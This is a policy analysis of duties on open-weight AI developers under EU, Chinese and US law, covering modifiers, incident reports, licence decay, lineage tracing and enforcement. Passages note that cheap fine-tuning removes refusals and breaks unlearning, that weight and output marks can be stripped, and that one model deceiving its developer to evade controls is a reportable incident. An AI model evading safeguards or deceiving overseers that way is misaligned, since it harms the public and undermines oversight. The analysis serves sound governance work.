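The European duties apply wherever the developer is based, provided it supplies the model on the EU market. The Chinese duty applies when the technology leaves China, and it covers the example release because the model has more than 2 trillion parameters. A Chinese developer would therefore have to deal with both EU and Chinese authorities. An American developer would have to deal with EU authorities but would have no duty to the US federal government before publishing the weights.

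Suppose the developer's testers find on 10 February that a modified copy can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. If the developer has signed the code, it has promised not to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but it judges for itself whether the risk is unacceptable. It could send the AI Office an interim report on 1 March without the test results. The Chinese form has no question about attacks, and an automatic licence wouldn't involve a test. No American agency would have the model. In all three jurisdictions, the developer would in practice decide whether to hold back the weights, and officials might not know it had faced that decision.

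Releasing the model first as a hosted service would change this in Europe. If the developer opened the service in the EU on 1 February and published the weights on 1 March, it would have to do the first round of testing earlier, and the full report would be due by 22 February. The AI Office would then have the results for a week before the weights were published. The report would have to cover the planned publication as well as the hosted service.

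Officials could use even a week to read the hacking results and ask the developer to wait. Lawmakers could give them longer by making the full report due 30 days before the weights of any model with systemic risk are uploaded. Open-weight developers would object that they already trail the best closed models by several months and would fall another month behind. The delay would do less harm to a company that sells hosted access in the meantime, as Moonshot did, than to a research group with no service to sell or to users who need a local copy because they can't send their data to someone else's servers.

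## Duties after release: modifiers, hosting platforms and incident reports

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people publish altered copies. They fine-tune the model for a language or an industry, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or merge its weights with another model's. The AI Act gives these modifiers a developer's duties only when their changes are very large.

### The one-third rule

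The European Commission treats a modifier as the developer of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines use compute as an indicator, so a modifier takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For the example release (1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP), the threshold is 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach it, a modifier would have to train the model on about 13.3 trillion more tokens, which would take 2.7 million chip-hours and cost about $5.4 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

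The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount of compute because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. A fixed limit would cover minor changes to large models but not major changes to small ones.

To calculate the cutoff, a modifier needs to know how many tokens the original developer used for training. The modifier can get the number of parameters from the weights, but not the amount of training text, and the documentation the Act requires for downstream companies doesn't include compute. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original training compute, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

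The second fallback can be far too low. For the smaller model (7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the actual threshold is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 72 times the fallback. A company that fine-tuned this model on 200 billion tokens would exceed the fallback and take on a developer's duties only because the original developer hadn't published a token count. The company could avoid this by using the public training summary. The summary would show that the developer used more than 10 trillion tokens, so the original training took at least 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and any modification below 8 × 10²³ FLOP must be under a third of the original compute. Developers could make this estimate unnecessary by publishing the training compute with the weights.

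### Cheap changes that alter safety

The modifications most likely to make a model dangerous fall far below the line. The table uses the same chips and prices as before.

| Modification of the example release | Added compute | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | Less than a billionth |
| $500 of training to remove refusals | 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 0.01% |
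| Reasoning training with 5% of the original compute, as for DeepSeek's R1 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 15% |
| A $1 million attack, the minimum budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study | 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 19% |
| Training on 13.4 trillion more tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Just over 100% |

The case in the first row is plausible. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Merging two models needs almost no training, so it adds almost nothing to the count.

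The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes the rule as forward-looking. Because the compute figure is only indicative, the AI Office could in principle treat someone who removes a model's safeguards as its developer, on the ground that removing them significantly changes the systemic risk. But someone who uploads an uncensored model anonymously is unlikely to file technical documentation.

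The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the line will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee many smaller modifications and should cover them in its own risk assessment. European law therefore deals with tampering below the line mainly before release, through worst-case evaluation, and does little about it afterwards.

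### What a large modifier must document

If a company trains the example release on another 15 trillion tokens of scientific text, using 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its technical documentation and its information for downstream companies need to cover only what it changed. Its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the new text. If the company is outside the Union, it must also appoint an authorised representative.

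Because the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company that modified it must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for systemic-risk models, including testing. The Commission limits the paperwork to the modification but doesn't limit the testing in the same way, which makes sense because nobody can test the added training separately from the rest of the model.

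Instead of a one-third rule, California's SB 53 has a threshold based on the compute that a developer has itself used or intends to use, so someone who lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model stays below it.

### Reporting incidents the developer can't see

The AI Act, the Code of Practice and SB 53 all require developers to report serious harm, but they define it differently:

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
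|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (systemic risk only) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
| Code of Practice | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
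| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Code's deadlines for a first report start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. After that report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it.

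SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the list suits closed models much better than open ones. One kind is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that leads to death or injury, but an open licence authorises everyone to download and change the weights. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which can't happen on someone else's machine where the developer has no controls. That leaves harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly, and loss of control that causes death or injury.

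The European rules cover more of what could happen with open weights, but the developer may have little to report. Criminals might, for example, use a modified copy of the example release to cause serious and irreversible disruption to a regional hospital network. If the police named the model on 10 May 2027, a developer that had signed the Code would have to send its first report by 12 May. The Code requires the developer to report the chain of events, the harm and, as far as it knows, the inputs involved and the safeguards that failed. The developer of a closed model could look up the account and read the prompts. The open-weight developer could report only how its own tests of similar attacks had gone, whether users of its hosted service had tried anything comparable, and which public copies of the model lack safeguards. If the police shared the criminals' files, it could also compare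 them with its release. Its only corrective measures would be to warn defenders and ask hosting sites to take down particular copies.

It would also rely on others to find out about the attack. The Code expects signatories to check sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to help users and modifiers report problems. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals, including patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models and checks of published modified copies. They concede that these signals would still leave gaps in what a developer can learn.

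*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes how large that gap is. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and known as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another warned that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material and that many organisations don't monitor for it.

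Many of the other problems affect closed models too. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and no central body collects reports. The experts Rao and colleagues consulted weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and they saw little incentive for companies to report anything. They also thought incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage. Harm spread thinly across thousands of people may never be recorded as an incident. The study used expert opinion to identify where monitoring fails and did not measure how many incidents go unreported.

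If developers must report only the incidents they become aware of, they have an incentive not to look for them. For open-weight models, regulators should therefore also require a public contact address in the model card and a short yearly statement of where the developer searched for incidents and what it found. Otherwise, when no incidents are reported, the AI Office can't tell whether the developer looked for any.

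### How far use restrictions survive in copies

A developer that can't monitor its users can still prohibit certain uses. These restrictions are hard to enforce, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that private companies will probably comply because of the legal risk. Companies must know about a restriction to comply with it.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how long restrictions stay visible. They listed all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between models and those they derive from. Starting from 1,916 original models whose licences restrict harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, they followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification.

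A program checked whether each descendant's licence still contained such restrictions. In a test on 200 licence texts, 96% of the licences it flagged did contain them, and it found 91% of those that did. The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps:

share after h steps = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

On this curve, about 59% of direct copies keep the restriction, 35% of copies of copies do, and 20% do after three steps.

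Xu and colleagues also examined whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms apply. They treated a case as undecidable if, for example, licence information was missing for the model or one of its ancestors. After seven steps, only 9% of models were decidable. The researchers call this depth the "governance horizon", the point at which at least 80% of descendants lack enough evidence.

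The problem appears well before the seventh step. After a single step, the terms of only 38% of models could be determined. The share rose above half at times between the second and fourth steps, then fell again. Most models are within the first few steps, so a regulator will often be unable to determine a modified model's terms, even when it is a direct copy of the original.

Ordinary software preserves licence terms better. On PyPI, the main library of Python packages, the researchers started with packages under a strict sharing licence and scored how strict the licences were at each step. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.42 after two steps, then roughly levelled off. They attribute the difference to the machine-readable lists in which packages name their dependencies. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities through its weights, but the parent's licence terms survive only if someone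 writes them down again. The comparison is loose because the measure for models concerns harmful uses, while the one for PyPI concerns rules on sharing code.

The study covers one site at one date and excludes repositories with restricted access. It measures visible terms rather than legal obligations, so a restriction may still bind someone whose copy doesn't mention it. Even when a label is present, it can be misleading. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 91,067 of them (39%), material with an unknown licence led to a product with a definite one.

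### What hosting platforms could do

Only the hosting platform sees both the original model and its published copies. But the European Commission treats whoever develops and uploads a model as its provider, so hosting sites such as Hugging Face have no developer's duties for other people's models. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to handle notices of illegal content, but a model without safeguards does not necessarily count as illegal content, and the Act rules out a general duty to monitor uploads.

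The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, goes further and divides responsibility among model developers, those who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. Tse and colleagues, who describe this division, note that each group can do different things. They see hosting platforms as the natural place to check who downloads a risky model.

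China's main proposal is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released it on 14 September under the guidance of the national internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 warns that outsiders can't easily audit the safeguards of closed models and that users can remove those of open models.

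According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules for open models. The rules would set out for downloaders a model's risks, its prohibited uses and the security responsibilities they take on. The framework is guidance, not law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

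A notice on the download page is easy to add. If people had to accept it before downloading, they would have a much weaker claim not to have known the terms than people who download files under an Apache 2.0 licence. This effect is lost when someone uploads a copy elsewhere without the notice, because people who download that copy have not accepted the terms.

Platforms could reduce this loss by passing licence terms on to later models. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically show the licences of the material a model builds on. Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule for models with missing licences. If the platform only copied terms from a model's ancestors, the horizon stayed at seven steps until the platform acted on at least half of the cases, and it changed reliably only when enforcement was nearly complete. Many model families have no ancestor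 with clear terms to copy. If every uploader also had to declare a licence, the average horizon reached 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%.

The second result is weaker than it looks because the simulation labels a model "restrictive" when nobody upstream has stated any terms. The model then counts as decidable, even though the label may be wrong. A platform would do better to refuse to publish a model until the uploader names its parent and chooses a licence.

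### The case against policing uploads

Platforms have good reasons to resist a broader duty. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and a reviewer can't tell from a model's weights whether it will help with a cyberattack. Someone would have to run it, and large models need expensive hardware. Uploaders also remove refusals for legitimate purposes, such as security research, so a ban on uncensored models would hinder defenders too. Strict rules on one site could also push uploads to a site with none.

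GitHub raised related objections in 2018, when the EU was considering upload filters for copyright. It argued that automated filters make mistakes, encourage sites to remove too much and are a heavy burden for smaller companies. The final directive exempted platforms for open-source software.

These objections are strong against a duty to inspect every upload, but much weaker against a duty to show a notice, require a field for the parent model or act on a specific complaint. Platforms already remove models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that in 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face took down models relating to Xi Jinping. Its staff cited the underlying project's licence in a published decision, and the company disclosed more about the removal request only after press coverage. The case shows that a platform can act on a licence. It also shows why a platform should publish its reasons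 and the source of each complaint.

### Tracing a copy to its source

Tracing matters for safety as well as for licences, because flaws pass from a model to its descendants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts designed for a parent model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 136 models flagged as vulnerable, only 0.8% of all those flagged, had served as the base for 419 others. One of the 136 had 24 descendants, which had been downloaded 11,925 times in total. A platform with a record of that model's lineage could warn the owners of all 24 at once.

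The simplest way to trace a modified model to its base model is to read the model card, where uploaders can name the base model, though many don't. In the survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), the worst barriers to tracing were undocumented base models and records scattered across several sites. Of the respondents who produce models, 36% also said that repeated modifications obscure earlier ones.

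Researchers are developing ways to fill in what uploaders leave out:

- **Matching file hashes.** This works only for exact copies, not for fine-tuned or compressed ones.
- **Inferring the parent from behaviour.** A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and should therefore inherit the parent's raised probabilities for text the parent trained on. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses this to work out which model came from which. A company could use the method to check that an outside contractor had really built on the model it specified.
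- **Rebuilding missing records.** *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combines recorded parent–child links with the files that describe each model's architecture, and tries to fill in missing information.
- **Marking the weights.** Before release, a developer can embed a hidden signal in the weights, or train the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and later look for it in a suspected copy.
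- **Marking the outputs.** A model can produce text with a statistical pattern that software detects, which could link harmful material to a model even when investigators don't have the files.

Tse and colleagues warn that people can, with some effort, defeat both the methods that infer which model another was built from and the marks placed in a model's weights, and that they can also remove marks from its outputs. These methods still make anonymous misuse harder. They would work best against careless uploaders, who account for much of the missing information that Xu and colleagues found. Only the developer can mark the original weights, and must do so before release, but Casper and colleagues found no documented way to trace copies of any of the ten model families they reviewed. Most of these methods also require the suspected copy, or at least access to it, so a model that stays on a criminal's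 own computer may be untraceable until the police seize the machine.

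## Enforcement and its legal limits

Every duty described so far depends on someone checking what developers file and acting when a document is false or missing. The European Commission can demand evidence from a developer, test its model and fine it. California and New York have much weaker powers, and the US Constitution limits what they can require. All three would struggle to penalise a developer that has no office or assets in their territory.

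### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes escalating powers. The Commission starts by requesting documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

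The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if discussions fail. A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The same maximum applies whether a developer intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, ignores a request for documents, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

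Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer turn off logging so that it can't see what they test. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so these powers matter mainly for what the developer hasn't published, such as a version without refusal training.

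When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may shrink an already small pool of candidates, since developers often hire the organisations that can test the most capable models.

Fines are slow because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, by which time a popular open-weight model would have spread widely. But the regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. This is the most useful power for open-weight models because officials could use it before the developer uploads the weights.

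Suppose the developer of the example release never sent the notification due on 30 November 2026, and the AI Office learned in February that the release was planned for 1 March. The missing notification could count as an apparent infringement, but the Office would still need evidence of an urgent risk and might have no test results. The developer could also challenge the order's legal basis. The AI Act lets the Commission set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and a court would have to decide whether this allows the Commission to give itself the power to block releases.

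Staffing also limits enforcement. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced and qualified outside evaluators even scarcer.

### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. DeepSeek therefore gets two more years to comply for R1, released in January 2025, than OpenAI gets for gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025.

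The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delays many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes who supervises products built on AI models. The AI Office generally supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the underlying model. The Office can inspect the company's premises in the Union and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. If the developer of the example release also ran a chatbot for European customers, the Office could use these powers to supervise the chatbot. The powers wouldn't help against a developer that only uploads weights, and the Office couldn't carry out these inspections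 at a company with no premises in the Union.

### Penalties in California and New York

The table compares European enforcement with the two state laws. New York's column applies from 1 January 2027.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek penalties | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Office that handles reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
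| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Specific power to test a model | Yes | No | No |
| Specific power to stop a release | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | EU whistleblower directive | Specific rules in SB 53 | General state labour law |

SB 53's penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or break their own safety framework. Large developers have more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of it. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but a company that expected to earn hundreds of millions from a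 release would not delay it to avoid a penalty of that size. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

The whistleblower rules may do more than the fines to enforce these duties. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The protection does not cover the outside contractors who often carry out safety tests. New York's general whistleblower law does cover independent contractors, as well as former employees.

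### Checking whether a disclosure is true

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". California trusts the companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The study recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluations and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also notes that the state must decide early on how to sort incident reports by urgency.

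So far, oversight relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire auditors, and no state office has a right to test a model before its release. The Attorney General can investigate, but only once something has raised suspicion of a violation.

When a model's weights are open, a university's failure to reproduce a published score could expose a false claim. An omission is much harder to detect. If a developer ran six hacking tests and published only the four with reassuring results, outsiders could confirm all four and never learn of the other two. The evidence would be in the company's records and its staff's memories, so whistleblower rules matter even when anyone can download the model.

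California could cheaply improve its chances of finding unsupported claims by choosing a few at random from each report and asking the developer for the records behind them. Because developers wouldn't know which claims officials would choose, they would have to keep evidence for all of them. The state would need a small technical team and perhaps a new legal power to demand records without first suspecting a violation.

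### A developer abroad with copies already online

The AI Act also applies to foreign developers, but it is harder to enforce abroad. Suppose a developer in Asia with no office in Europe publishes the example release without appointing a representative or filing a risk report or any other document. Within a week, other people have copied the weights to several sites.

If a developer outside the EU ignores the AI Office's letters, the Commission can impose a fine, but it would have trouble collecting, since courts in one country generally don't enforce another country's regulatory fines. The debt could still give the company a reason to settle if it hopes to open a European office or sell shares in Europe. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. Once the fine is final,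 the Commission has another five years to collect it.

The Commission could also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. An order would affect the various ways of getting the model very differently:

| Source of the model | Likely effect of a restriction |
|---|---|
| Developer's paid service | Strong if it has European customers or payment partners |
| Official download page | Strong if the hosting platform cooperates |
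| European cloud companies that offer the model | Moderate; they aren't the model's developer, but customers may leave |
| Copies posted by hobbyists | Weak |
| Copies on private machines | None |

The difference arises partly because the Act applies only to commercial supply. A cloud company that offers the example release meets this condition, but a student who shares the files with strangers probably does not.

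Regulators' best source of leverage over a developer is its paid services. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling "the stack around it", meaning the other products and services customers need. A company with this strategy loses money if Europe closes its market to those services, even though the weights remain free. Threatening to close the market doesn't work on a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

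A withdrawal also affects honest users more than criminals. Banks and hospitals would stop using the model on their lawyers' advice, while an attacker with a copy would keep using it. Withdrawal is therefore a poor response to missing paperwork for a model that seems safe. It makes more sense before release, or when legitimate users are at risk, for example from a hidden flaw in the model.

European legislators have acknowledged the problem in another part of the Omnibus, a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The preamble says providers should respond when people get around a system's safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how the system was released, and it mentions open-source releases as an example.

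If a foreign developer discloses nothing, governments can test the weights themselves. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI could measure this without DeepSeek's cooperation, but it could not learn from the weights which risks the company had known about before release.

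### Export controls and Chinese models

American officials have considered going further than testing. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

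Export controls can keep chips and American technology from a Chinese developer, but they can't stop it from releasing its own model, because they govern what leaves the United States. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on its main export blacklist in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how export controls can restrict access to an American company's closed models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the order required a licence for foreigners to access the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order was based on a law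 on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a hosted model is an export, because the US Commerce Department has traditionally regulated the transfer of artefacts such as source code. Downloading weights is much closer to such a transfer. But American export rules generally exclude published technology, so the department would have to act before the weights are first uploaded.

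Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious one, since a developer needs thousands of them to train a large model. CNAS accuses Chinese developers of evading the controls by smuggling American-designed chips and using data centres abroad. It favours direct action against the developers over a ban on their models. A more sceptical essay in Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads worldwide through open-weight releases.

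Chip controls and sanctions don't make Chinese developers produce risk reports. The United States has more leverage over the American companies that offer Chinese models to customers. A rule could require a cloud company to run specified safety tests, or obtain their results, before it sells access to a powerful open-weight model, whoever trained it. The rule wouldn't cover people who run their own copies, but it would cover many businesses and wouldn't require Beijing's cooperation.

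### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict or compel speech. A licensing rule for open weights could restrict speech if weights count as speech. A disclosure duty could compel speech even if weights don't count as speech, because it requires a company to write documents.

The leading precedent concerns encryption. According to a Lawfare essay, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption algorithm. The department refused permission to share either the source code or a paper describing the algorithm. A federal district court held that both were speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication.

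Programmers can read source code like Bernstein's and learn ideas from it, but nobody can learn an idea by looking at a model's 2.2 trillion weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. However, they also classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so they consider the constitutional problem unresolved.

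Another essay in Lawfare argues that Congress may restrict the transfer of weights because of what they do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code. On the other side, a third Lawfare essay describes a large language model as trained on a body of speech, with weights that reflect that speech's statistical properties. On this view, weights are more like a compressed library than a machine part.

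The functional argument seems stronger for a narrow law based on measured ability, such as a model's score on a hacking test. It is much weaker if the government objects to the views in a model's output. CNAS reports that CAISI found "deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party" in Chinese models, and a ban that relied on this finding would target what the models express. A Chinese developer operating abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own. But Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, so American users or platforms could challenge such a ban.

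### Compelled disclosure compared with licensing

American courts usually uphold laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to a public purpose and not too burdensome. They are more skeptical of laws that require companies to give opinions. Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky's legislature, warns that courts often strike down compelled disclosures that are subjective, editorial or overly burdensome. He cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The reports were for the state, not the public, so confidentiality alone doesn't remove the legal problem.

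Developers of open-weight models would probably have little chance of avoiding a duty to state their training compute, release date or number of test attempts. A duty to explain why a catastrophic risk is acceptable is more open to legal challenge because it requires a judgement. It still differs from the requirement in *NetChoice*, since a risk of cyberattacks concerns what a product can do, not whether someone's speech is harmful. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by prioritizing test results and procedures and asking for few opinions.

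The first cases will probably come from California. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, call the state an early test case for whether AI transparency mandates violate the First Amendment. A ruling on xAI's challenge to the state's training data law wouldn't settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because SB 53 concerns severe risks, which give the state a stronger reason to require disclosure.

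A licence is harder to defend because it lets an official prevent publication altogether. Vagle proposes that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a court could strike down a law without those protections if it later decided that weights are protected speech.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly and, to stop a film, to go to court and prove that the law didn't protect it. For the example release, an agency might have 30 days to examine the test results. If it wanted to block the upload, it would have to persuade a judge, and if it did nothing, the developer could publish. This would work like a notification duty with a waiting period. The agency would need most of its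 evidence within those 30 days, so it would depend on a good risk report from the start.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of them for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add similar language to a defence bill later that year also failed.

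In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, including any that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The order can lead to lawsuits and pressure states through federal funding, but it can't repeal a state law.

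SB 53 and the RAISE Act have survived so far. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and New York had opened registration under the RAISE Act. Some federal proposals would add duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe one, a bipartisan House bill called the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission would write rules on what developers must disclose about their training data.

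Developers have a fair argument for a single national standard, because fifty different forms would cost money without making any model safer. The argument is currently weak for severe risks, because New York copied most of California's text and SB 53 lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would leave the largest American open-weight developers with no general duty in the United States to publish a safety framework or risk summary. Neither state law covers the example release, but a federal law with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would.

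## The arguments for and against such duties

A disclosure duty can be constitutional and still do more harm than good. Some critics argue that open-weight models add little risk, that openness already reveals what a regulator needs to know, or that compliance costs help large companies and Chinese competitors. Others think disclosure is too weak and want developers to publish weights only after showing that a model is safe. Developers and civil society groups disagree among themselves. Much of the public argument is about bans rather than disclosure duties.

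### How much risk a release adds

Opponents of special rules for open weights usually start from marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step test for it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
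4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The group included academics and staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, all companies with an interest in open models. They applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They concluded that these six studies could not show on their own that open models increase the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

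The marginal-risk test doesn't always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from image models, because people can fine-tune them to make sexual images of a specific person and run them on a phone. They found a low marginal risk from using language models to discover software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no case of criminals succeeding with an open model.

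The finding on software flaws is less convincing now. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Since then, GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a closed model released five months before its own weights. These results show what the models can do, not that criminals are using them, but anyone repeating the fourth step today would find evidence that didn't exist in 2024. The test itself is still sound, because Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved.

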